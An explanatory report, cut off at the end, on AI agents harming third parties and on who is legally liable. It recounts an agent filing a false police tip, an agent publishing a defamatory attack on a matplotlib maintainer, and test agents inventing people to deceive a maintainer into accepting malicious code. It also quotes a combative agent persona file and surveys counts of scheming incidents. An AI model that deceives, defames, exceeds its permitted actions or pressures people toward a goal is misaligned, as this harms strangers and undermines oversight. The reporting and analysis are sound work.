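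To protect recipients, a limit has to count the messages each person receives. If iLands kept one shared list and let its agents together send each stranger only one email a week, Sebo would have received one email instead of 40. Tang's "cross-agent deduplication" appears to mean something similar. The limit would still apply only within one platform, because a second company with its own 27,000 agents would have its own list. The unsubscribe link has the same limitation, and it also requires the recipient to deal with at least one email first.

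### A false tip to the police

Claude Haiku 4.5 had nothing to sell or promote when it contacted the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic was both the model's developer and its operator. The company said the model was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One of the pages was the police department's site for unsolved murders, which has a form for tips.

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July the model filled in the form. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although it had seen nobody. It named the area around a street mentioned on the page and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators, and that officials did not explain why.

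The instructions had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. They were evidently written with damage to websites in mind, and a false witness statement does not damage the website. A list of forbidden actions for an agent on random pages will miss some, because it has to be written before anyone knows which pages will come up. A rule letting the agent fill in forms but not submit them would have covered this form and any other.

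Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) counts this among four kinds of unintended behaviour. The other three involved getting into or around computer systems, for example by exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the break-ins by its models that it had disclosed earlier. That is a fair assessment of the outcome in Philadelphia, but the good outcome was due to a spam filter and not to anything Anthropic had done. A tip that got through could have wasted detectives' time or drawn attention to an innocent person who fitted the description.

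Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it happened, and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay unacceptable. AI Village and iLands heard from angry recipients within days, but the police didn't know they had reason to complain, so discovery depended on the operator reading its own logs.

Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) reports another case, based only on a user's claim that ChatGPT emailed the FBI from their linked Gmail account without permission. If the claim is true, the mistake would be a familiar one, since connecting an account so that an agent can read messages may also let it send them. An outsider would need the session log to tell whether the agent acted on its own, misread a request, or sent an email that the user had approved without looking closely.

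### Who bears the cost

Finding a stranger's address and writing a message takes effort, which limits how many strangers a person contacts. That effort is also a rough signal to the recipient that the sender thought the message worth sending. An agent removes most of the sender's effort, but reading and answering the message takes the recipient as much effort as before.

By iLands' figures, an average agent costs 23 cents a day to run. If reading and dismissing an email takes a minute, and the recipient's time is worth $30 an hour, one email costs the recipient 50 cents, more than double the agent's cost for the day. If each of the 27,000 agents sent one email a day, recipients would lose 450 hours a day, worth $13,500, while the platform would cost about $6,200 a day to run. The minute and the hourly rate are assumptions, but recipients would still lose more than the platform spends if each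 email took only half a minute.

None of that loss appears in the agent's balance or the operator's bill. An agent pursuing its own goal will therefore send emails that do more harm than good overall, even when it makes no mistakes, and a more capable agent may send more of them. Operators could counter this by telling the agent to consider the recipient, setting a budget for outbound messages or having a person approve each one. AI Village did none of these before Christmas, and the Philadelphia instructions were mostly about protecting accounts and data.

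These messages can also do harm beyond taking up people's time. A journalist who reads that teachers already use a game may repeat the claim, and a charity may consider a tool because it believes that Heifer uses it. Pike lost perhaps a minute to the thank-you note, and he clearly didn't mind losing that time.

### Do real-world tests need real strangers?

After Pike's angry post, Adam Binksmith, who co-created AI Village, wrote in reply to Willison that the team had told the agents, in their prompt and by message, not to send unsolicited emails. He conceded that they should probably have done this when the agents first wrote to charities, but defended giving the agents email. The project tests how well agents handle real tasks, such as running a merchandise shop or organising an event, and no agent can do those without dealing with people. Binksmith thought the emails had wasted very little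 time. In *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'*, Hawking also quotes his view that watching how agents pursue open-ended goals is "valuable and important".

Binksmith was right that AI Village wasted little of people's time, at least with the autumn emails. At a minute each, a few dozen emails take less than an hour. The argument gets weaker as more people run agents, because each operator can truthfully call its own share small, while someone in Sebo's position receives emails from all of their agents.

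Willison objected to letting agents email real people without anyone reviewing the messages first. Willison expected agents to make mistakes, and wrote that taking up a stranger's time "needs to remain a uniquely human decision". AI Village's November post had instead treated the false claims in the emails as the interesting problem, and had called it lucky that most of the addresses were invented.

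AI Village needed to give the agents some instruction, because they had a browser and free use of a computer, and an agent without an account could have registered for a free one elsewhere. Willison at first thought a line in a prompt was a poor remedy when AI Village could have taken away the accounts. The instruction seems to have worked. Binksmith reported that the agents accepted it at once, and during the 2026 fundraiser, when a similar restriction applied, they mostly advertised to other AIs.

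That fundraiser also suggests that Binksmith had a point about the drawbacks of such a rule, since direct outreach had brought in some of the money in 2025. An agent running a shop has to answer its customers, and researchers learn little about its abilities if it can't. But those customers, unlike Pike, chose to make contact. AI Village could have found out whom an agent would thank and what it would say by letting it write the email without sending it. Researchers need to deliver an email only to study the recipient's reaction, and they can recruit people for that, as Heiding and Lermen did for their phishing experiments. Volunteers may read their email more patiently than strangers do, so the results would probably make the agents look somewhat better than they are.

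## Can an agent harm a particular person without being told to?

The agents that emailed Rob Pike and Jeff Sebo wasted their time but did not attack them. In February 2026, however, an OpenClaw agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code, probably without being told to. In July 2026, agents tried to deceive real people during a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies what advanced models can do. AISI had the records of the test and had not instructed the agents to deceive anyone.

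### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Matplotlib is a free Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh is one of its volunteer maintainers, whose work includes deciding which code changes from outsiders to accept. As he explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), coding agents had led to so many poor contributions that the project now required any new code to come with a human who could show that they understood it.

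On 10 February 2026, according to NDTV, the GitHub account crabby-rathbun submitted a pull request to matplotlib that appeared to make one operation about 36% faster. The account belonged to an OpenClaw agent with the persona "MJ Rathbun". Shambaugh closed the pull request because matplotlib reserves the task for human beginners. He had found the possible improvement himself, and had spent longer describing and measuring it than the fix would have taken, so that a newcomer could learn from doing it. The maintainers later dropped the idea because the gain was fragile and varied between machines.

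The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent had gone through Shambaugh's past code and searched the web for personal information about him. In the post, it accused him of prejudice, attributed his decision to insecurity and fear of competition, and presented invented details as fact. Mossdorf reports in *WTF* that it also argued that matplotlib had welcomed a 25% speed-up from Shambaugh but not a 36% speed-up from an AI. The agent then linked to the post under the closed request and added, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

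After people discussed the attack in the same thread, the agent published an apology. It wrote, "I crossed a line in my response to a Matplotlib maintainer" (crabby-rathbun, 2026), and promised to read project guidelines more carefully and to comment on the work instead of the people. It left the attack online and kept offering code to other projects.

### The operator's account

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and had left the agent running all that time. The operator's account, which Shambaugh reproduces, describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine. The operator switched it between models from several companies so no single company could see everything it was doing.

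The agent set its own timed reminders to look for projects, submit code and answer comments. Most of the operator's messages to it were five to ten words long. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent posted it. After the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it, "you should act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also quotes the operator's apology to Shambaugh, offered only "if" the experiment had harmed him.

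If this account is true, the agent had been bringing comments to a person, who had told it to stop. The operator had also told it to blog frequently about its work, so the operator could follow its progress without receiving messages. The agent's progress reports were therefore public, and anything it wrote about a disagreement with a named person went straight onto the web, where the operator might read it later.

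The operator also published the agent's personality file, SOUL.md. It contains these lines, among others:

- "Your a scientific programming God!"
- "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you. Push back when necessary."
- "Always support the USA 1st ammendment and right of free speech."
- "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game."

Shambaugh found the file remarkable mainly because it was so ordinary. People who want a model to misbehave usually have to trick it into ignoring its safety training, and this file contains no such tricks. It describes a proud, combative programmer, and a model playing that part could easily treat a rejected contribution as bullying. The last line, the file's only real restriction, should have ruled out the attack. But it is vague, and the instruction to push back against bullying gives the agent a reason to treat a counterattack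 as its duty. The file also has no equivalent of the sentence in OpenClaw's stock version about checking before taking public actions that nobody asked for.

### Did somebody order the attack?

Shambaugh considered three explanations and put odds on each.

| Explanation | Odds | Evidence that Shambaugh gives for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval | 75% | It was active day and night for 59 hours. It researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could. Its style differs from the operator's. It apologised and attacked nobody else. The operator denies involvement. |
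| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could have made up the whole account, could message the agent at any time, and waited six days to come forward. |
| A human wrote it while posing as an AI | 5% | Nobody had seen an attack of this kind before. By one estimate, humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents. |

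The 75% covers a range of possibilities. At one end, the operator wrote the combative personality file and was careless about what would follow. At the other, the agent made the file combative through gradual edits, which OpenClaw allows. Misspellings such as "ammendment" suggest a human author, but other lines read like a model's prose, and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech were added. Shambaugh thinks the operator wrote some lines and the agent added others.

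The 59 hours come from GitHub activity data that Shambaugh compiled with a reader's help. The agent worked at regular intervals from Tuesday evening to Friday morning and published the attack eight hours in. Hardly anyone could keep up that schedule, so the data is strong evidence against a human posing as an AI. It is much weaker evidence that nobody ordered the attack, because the operator could have ordered it in a single short message, and GitHub has no record of such messages. The writing style is likewise evidence of who composed the text, not of who asked for it.

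The gap between 75% and 20% therefore depends largely on testimony. The operator had an obvious reason to play down any involvement. The agent wrote on GitHub that its operator had given it guidance only after the incident, but it also claimed to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh advised against relying much on the comment. The apology is better evidence, since someone running the agent to provoke people would probably have continued. The attention may also have offered a way to make money, because somebody launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading on Hacker News, though Shambaugh suspects that unconnected opportunists were responsible.

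Sceptics doubted that the evidence showed the agent was autonomous. When the security expert Bruce Schneier linked to the story in *Malicious AI* (2026), a reader named Daniel Feenberg objected that nobody can know this without seeing the prompt. Willison (2026) thought an OpenClaw agent might well do such a thing by itself, but pointed out that its owner could also easily make it do so. Shambaugh had noted that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write this kind of attack when asked on their websites. A commenter on his blog replied that anyone wanting such an attack would instead ask for an emotional response arguing against discrimination, which a model might well agree to write.

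The sceptics are right that the case is unproven. Settling it would require the operator's messages, the full prompts and dated versions of the personality file. The operator has released no logs, and because the agent used several companies' models, no single company has the complete record. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) accordingly describes the agent as having "allegedly" published the attack.

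Shambaugh thinks that whether the operator ordered the attack matters less than people assume. If the operator did, one person can now harass thousands cheaply and without being traced. If nobody did, software attacked a person who was obstructing its task. The distinction makes little difference to the victim, but it matters a great deal for preventing the next attack, because a careless operator might accept a default setting that holds posts for review, while a malicious one would switch it off. It is also relevant to the operator's legal liability.

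### What happened to Shambaugh afterwards

The attack did not get the code accepted, but it persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog rather than to his account or the GitHub thread. This is one person's impression of a scattered discussion, but it is plausible, because people who read only one page see only one side of the dispute, and checking an accusation takes much longer than reading it.

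On 13 February the technology site Ars Technica published an article on the case that quoted sentences Shambaugh had never written. Two days later, in its *Editor's Note* (2026), Ars Technica admitted that an AI tool had generated the quotations. According to the reporter's explanation in Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes*, an AI tool meant to extract exact quotations would not process Shambaugh's post because it described harassment, and the reporter then pasted the text into ChatGPT. Ars Technica later fired the reporter, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

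Although the agent isn't to blame for a journalist's failure to check quotations, Shambaugh had two false accounts of himself to correct within days. Ars Technica had an editor who could retract its article, but Shambaugh had nobody to complain to about the agent's account because nobody could find the agent's operator.

Shambaugh also had advantages in coping that most people would lack. He already knew that the author was an agent, not an obsessive human who might want to hurt him. He had removed his personal details from data brokers' sites long before, and he could spend hours that same day writing a reply.

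### AISI's tests in July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge inside simulated computer networks, which AISI was using to compare seven models. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

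In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had noticed an attempted sabotage and posted a warning. Carrier Management (2026) reports that two other users replied, explaining in detail why he was wrong. Demir didn't change his mind, and he believed he had caught a human hacker until AISI contacted him.

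AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. They found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI concedes that several cases came close to causing harm, and that people's vigilance, not any technical barrier, prevented worse outcomes.

Feenberg's objection doesn't apply here, because AISI wrote the prompts and could read the transcripts. AISI reports that nobody told the agent to deceive people and that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent behaving in a sustained, potentially deceptive way towards a real person without being specifically told to.

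However, the conditions were far from ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse for hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. It had allowed open internet access so that agents could download tools. Its instructions did not forbid them to contact people or use the internet in other ways, because earlier models had not seemed to need such a rule. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the challenge appear unsolvable within the permitted scope. The mistake can't be the full explanation, since agents in other runs had the information they needed and did the same.

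AISI also cannot yet say when an agent understood that it was acting in the real world and when it thought the people were part of the exercise, and its evidence so far is mixed. The answer would help a developer decide what to fix, but it makes little difference to someone in Demir's position, because an agent that mistakes a stranger for a character in a test can deceive that stranger just as well.

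AISI's records establish that an agent can single out and deceive a person without being told to, but only under test conditions. Shambaugh's case happened in ordinary use, with a framework that anyone can download, but its records are incomplete. In both cases, the agent needed a maintainer's approval to reach its goal and tried to get it by influencing the maintainer or public opinion, when it could have moved on to something else. A goal, unsupervised access to the public internet and a person in the way appear to have been enough, without a grudge or a wish to do harm.

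Neither case shows how often this happens. Shambaugh's attacker was one agent out of an unknown number. AISI's totals were 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5, 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models. Those rates can't be applied to everyday use, where filters are on and tasks are mostly unrelated to hacking. They don't reliably measure even the tested models, because the runs influenced one another when one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

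### Attempts to count incidents

The most systematic count is *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, with funding from AISI. It searched the social network X for posts in which people shared screenshots or links showing AI systems misbehaving. It counted cases of scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what the user or developer intends. It also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which was either covert or against those intentions, but not both.

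| Stage, for 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | Number left |
|---|---|
| Collect posts that match search terms and include an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 |
| Have a cheap language model discard the clearly irrelevant ones | 183,420 |
| Have Claude Opus 4.6 score the rest from 0 to 9 for strength of evidence, and keep scores of 5 or more | 895 |
| Merge posts about the same incident and remove experiments | 698 |

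To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. Agreement was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between the model and their combined score, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. So the model rates posts about as an expert would. The check can't show that the posts are genuine, since a well-made fake screenshot could fool an expert too.

Of the 698 incidents, 516 got the lowest qualifying score, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. Only one, the attack on Shambaugh, scored 8, and none scored 9. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concluded, partly because the operator had shared the prompt, that the attack appeared to be the agent's own doing and not the result of malicious prompting. That conclusion therefore relies partly on the word of an anonymous operator, and Shambaugh himself gave the operator's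 story a three-in-four chance of being true.

The finding that attracted most attention was growth. The study found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. But the number of incidents that appear on X is roughly

*U* × *q* × *s*

where *U* is how much people use agents, *q* is how often an agent misbehaves per use, and *s* is the share of incidents that somebody notices and posts. If use tripled and the share that people post rose by half, the count would rise 4.5-fold even though the agents behaved exactly as before. The comparison with all screened posts is a partial check on *s*. It provides no information about *U*, and this was the winter in which OpenClaw became popular. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they have no denominator and can't tell greater use from worse behaviour.

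The paper also lists other weaknesses in its data. X over-represents programmers, many people never report what they see, and companies often forbid staff to share transcripts, so the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher. But some reports may be fake or exaggerated, and it is often hard to tell whether an agent that deletes the wrong files was pursuing a different goal or had misunderstood. The most severe harms in the collection, such as deleted databases, were among the hardest to attribute to scheming.

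The Centre has since turned the prototype into a standing Loss of Control Observatory. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the observatory counted over 300 incidents in July, nearly double June's count. July's count was close to the 319 that the study found for the month to mid-March, and June's was well below it. Unless the observatory changed its method, the monthly count fell in the spring and then recovered, which suggests that it has not risen steadily. Eastern Eye (2026) reports more than 1,600 cases for the year, most of them posted by software developers.

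Other collections are smaller and select their cases differently. The AI Incident Database relies heavily on news stories, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their incidents there. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intention. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests, 21 from Anthropic's published reports on its models, and five from OpenAI and from companies that shared them anonymously. In 25 of the 44, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to hide something. None of the agents effectively erased its traces, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

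None of these figures measures harm to third parties. METR's catalogue covers agents that act against their users' wishes, so it excludes an agent that bothers a stranger while doing what its operator wanted. The Centre's collection consists mostly of people's complaints about their own AI tools, such as an OpenClaw agent that cleared hundreds of emails from its user's inbox and ignored repeated commands to stop. Third parties are also less likely to report anything, because they may not know an agent was involved. Demir thought he was arguing with people, and he wouldn't have known to report an AI incident if AISI hadn't contacted him.

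## Who is legally responsible for what an agent does to a third party?

Nobody can sue an agent, so a third party harmed by one must hold a person or company responsible. The operator usually faces the most legal risk because they chose the goal and connected the accounts. Whether the operator must pay depends on older rules about carelessness, employees, defective products and contracts, none of which fully fits agents. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether anyone owes a third party compensation for an action that an agent chose by itself. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) called the question "wide open" in June, and the main lawsuits over agents' own actions began only in the autumn.

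### Why the software can't be the defendant

A defendant has to be a legal person, meaning someone or something that can own property, owe duties and pay a judgment. Companies qualify because statutes give them that status. No US state or EU country has given it to an AI system, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws against doing so.

The word "agent" causes confusion here because in law it means a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of US case law that judges often follow, excludes computer programs from this definition and calls them "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A software company can still be a legal agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mobley v. Workday*, a 2024 case in which a federal court in California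 let a job applicant argue that Workday itself, which sells AI screening tools, had acted as the employers' agent.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. The chatbot had assured Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which contradicted the airline's policy. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has also refused to treat AI agents as independent actors, according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026).

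Responsibility could fall on several people and companies, none of whom has all the relevant information. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know the weaknesses of their models but not how customers will use them. Users know what they want the system to do but may never hear about those weaknesses.

### The operator's negligence

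To win a negligence claim, a third party must show that the operator owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused harm of a kind for which courts award damages. US courts often explain reasonable care with a comparison. A person should take a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is what the precaution costs, *P* is the chance of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the harm. Suppose that reading an agent's blog post before publication costs the operator $1 of time, and that one post in 5,000 would do somebody $20,000 of damage. The expected damage is $4 per post, so an operator who skips the reading is careless. In practice nobody has a reliable figure for *P*.

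Most negligence claims over unwanted email would fail the harm requirement, because courts rarely award damages for annoyance, or for lost time or money without injury or property damage. Jeff Sebo, who received about 40 emails from iLands agents in a week, would probably get nothing. A person would have a better claim if an agent had deleted their family photographs.

An operator is liable only for harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen, and the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* that this test fits unpredictable software badly. People use agents because they find their own ways of reaching a goal, including ways that nobody had thought of. If neither the operator nor the developer could have predicted a harmful step, a court may find neither at fault, leaving the third party to bear the loss. Reed and colleagues cite a similar argument by the legal scholar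 Andrew Selbst that many AI errors will be unforeseeable unless people can see how the system reaches its decisions.

Blycha and colleagues reply that liability depends on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the precise way it came about. In one case they cite, *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (House of Lords, 1963), workers had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a boy was burned when one fell in and caused an explosion. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children played, so the workers' employer was liable. On this view, it is enough for an operator to foresee that an agent with a blog and no reviewer may publish something false about someone, even if the operator could not foresee an attack on a particular programmer.

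This reply gets stronger with every incident that becomes public. In January 2026 an operator could plausibly have said that hardly anyone expected an agent to attack a person who had turned down its code, but that claim would be less convincing today. Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable, and as evidence of poor safeguards. But the reply only helps to show that somebody should have taken care. Yao (2026) objects in *Acting with AI* that it doesn't settle how to divide the blame between an operator and a developer who could both have foreseen trouble.

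In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". This rule comes from AB 316, which has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

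The statute therefore changes less than it may appear to. A third party still has to prove every part of the claim, and operators who can't argue that the agent acted by itself can still argue, perhaps on the same facts, that they could not have foreseen what it would do. The law firm Baker Botts thinks AB 316 only made explicit what courts were likely to conclude anyway. The statute does at least stop developers from arguing that an agent's choice broke the chain of causation, and it may discourage companies from trying Air Canada's argument in California. But the unpredictability that worried legislators is still a problem for claimants. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) observed that courts may struggle to apply foreseeability and blame to systems whose behaviour even their developers can't foresee, and the bill kept foreseeability as a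 defence.

### Treating the agent like an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If courts applied this rule to AI agents, a third party would not have to show that the operator was careless, which would remove most of the difficulty of establishing what the operator could foresee.

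Strictly, vicarious liability can't apply, because it requires an employee who has committed a wrong. Software owes nobody a duty and can't be careless, so it has no liability that could pass to the operator. A court could instead ask whether a person who did the same thing would have been liable, but that would extend the law.

A court would also have to decide whether the agent resembled an employee or an independent contractor. The usual test is who controls how the work is done. Someone who directs the work is an employer and is liable for the worker's wrongs, while someone who only orders a result, as a homeowner does with a roofer, generally is not. An operator who reads every draft is therefore more likely to be liable than one who gives the agent a vague goal and leaves it unsupervised. Kolt objects that such a test rewards operators who do not supervise. The operator of the agent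 that attacked Scott Shambaugh told it to respond to comments without asking, and under this test that message would help the operator.

Kolt's objection is right about tests of actual supervision, but it is weaker against the Restatement's test, which depends on whether the employer has the *right* to control how the work is done, even if the employer never uses it. An operator can rewrite an agent's instructions or switch it off at any time, which is more control than any employer has over a person. A court that took this test seriously would treat nearly every operator as an employer. Contractor law also has exceptions for dangerous work and for careless choice of contractor, so even the homeowner doesn't always escape liability.

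### Defective products

A third party may prefer to sue the developer or the framework author, who may have more money than the operator or be easier to find. Under US product liability law, the claimant must show that a commercial seller supplied a product, that the product was defective when supplied, and that the defect caused injury or property damage. If the claim is about the product's design, most courts also want evidence of a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk.

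For agents, such an alternative is easy to find, since AutoGPT already asked for the user's approval by default in 2023. The developer of a framework that posts to the public web without offering this check would struggle to argue that no other design was practical. AutoGPT's developer could respond that the user had to turn the check off deliberately.

It is less certain that courts will treat a language model as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida ruled in May 2025 that a mother whose son had died after long conversations with a chatbot could pursue product claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas in the conversations. The court did not decide whether those claims should succeed. An agent's false accusation is closer to an idea than to a design feature, so a claimant would have to base the case on the agent's lack of a check against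 such accusations rather than on the words themselves. Even then, product liability usually does not cover harm only to reputation or finances.

An agent maker's terms of service do not bind a third party who never accepted them, so they do not by themselves block a claim against the maker. Proskauer's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the terms of the Humane AI Pin, a wearable assistant, which disclaimed responsibility for any damage and required users to cover claims arising from their use. AutoGPT's terms were similar. Such terms may let the maker recover its costs from the user after a third party's claim, if the user can pay.

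The EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon make claims against software makers easier. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software as a product. The injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and they must presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is probably right. Blycha and colleagues note that courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. A maker therefore can't escape liability by showing that the product behaved well when it was sold.

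The directive compensates only individuals, though, and only for certain harms.

| What an agent does to a third party | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Deletes private photographs | Yes, as destruction of data not used for professional purposes |
| Harasses someone until a doctor diagnoses a psychiatric condition | Yes, as medically recognised damage to psychological health |
| Deletes a company's customer database | No, because the data are professional |
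| Damages someone's reputation with false claims | No |
| Talks someone into a bad purchase | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Takes up someone's time with unwanted email | No |

Most of what agents have done to strangers so far falls in the lower half of the table. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes an agent framework is therefore probably exempt, while a company that builds the same code into a paid product is liable for its defects.

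In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, which would have helped with some of the remaining harms. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Europeans whose reputation or finances suffer because of an agent must therefore rely on national law and usually meet the ordinary burden of proof.

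### Liability without fault

Under negligence law, people harmed by an agent are compensated only if someone failed to take reasonable care. If reasonable care can't remove the risk that an agent will harm outsiders, some of them will go uncompensated. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises this as a reason to doubt that negligence is adequate for such cases. The alternative is strict liability, under which whoever runs or builds the agent pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were.

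US courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The activity must carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes care, and it must not be in common use. Agents don't qualify because they are ordinary consumer software, and an agent that writes emails hardly ever threatens physical harm anyway. A closer comparison is the rule in many places that the owner of a dog that has bitten before is liable for the next bite, because the owner knows the dog is dangerous. An operator who leaves an agent running after it has attacked someone is in a similar position, though no court has drawn that comparison.

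The main argument for strict liability is that it doesn't depend on evidence a stranger can't get. Sebo would not need to know what anyone at iLands foresaw. Strict liability would also make operators and developers take into account harm that now falls on recipients. Blycha and colleagues reply that it could deter people from using agents at all unless there is some way to manage and insure the exposure. Everyday harm seems insurable, since Yao cites a policy for small businesses that the insurer HSB introduced in March 2026. It is less clear that anyone could insure the worst cases. A November complaint by four nonprofits, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

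Strict liability for agents would therefore probably need a statute, at least for harm that isn't physical. Several US senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Without waiting for a statute, Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026 on grounds that include strict liability, negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). That suit concerns a chatbot's effects, though, not an agent's actions.

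### When an agent makes a promise

Contract law is better equipped for agents than tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the act, such a program can form a contract for its user even if no human knew the terms. The drafters were thinking of automatic ordering systems, which follow their programming. The statute doesn't cover what happens when a program agrees to something its user never wanted.

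Yao describes a case in which Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While Heyneman slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and promised that Heyneman would buy a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). Heyneman could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

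With a human assistant, a court would ask about apparent authority. The principal is bound if the principal's own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the assistant could make the deal. Giving an AI agent access to your email account may well create that impression, especially if the other side thinks it is writing to the account's owner. But a promise of a large payment in return for a speaking slot might lead a careful businessperson to ask for confirmation, and the larger the promise, the weaker the claim that relying on it was reasonable.

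The United Nations' model law on automated contracting, which countries may adopt, reaches a similar result more directly. As Reed and colleagues describe it, the user is responsible for what the system agrees to, unless the other party knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. This seems a sensible way to divide the risk, because only the user can set a spending limit, but the other party should not profit from an obvious mistake they notice.

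The tribunal decided *Moffatt* as a case of negligent misrepresentation, although it is often cited as a contract case. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and the passenger had relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money. That reasoning could help third parties who have no contract. For example, AI Village's agents told charities that Heifer International had adopted their benefits tool. If a charity had spent money on the tool because of that claim, it might have recovered the money. The hard part would be showing that it was reasonable to believe an unsolicited email.

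### Using the agent's log to decide who pays

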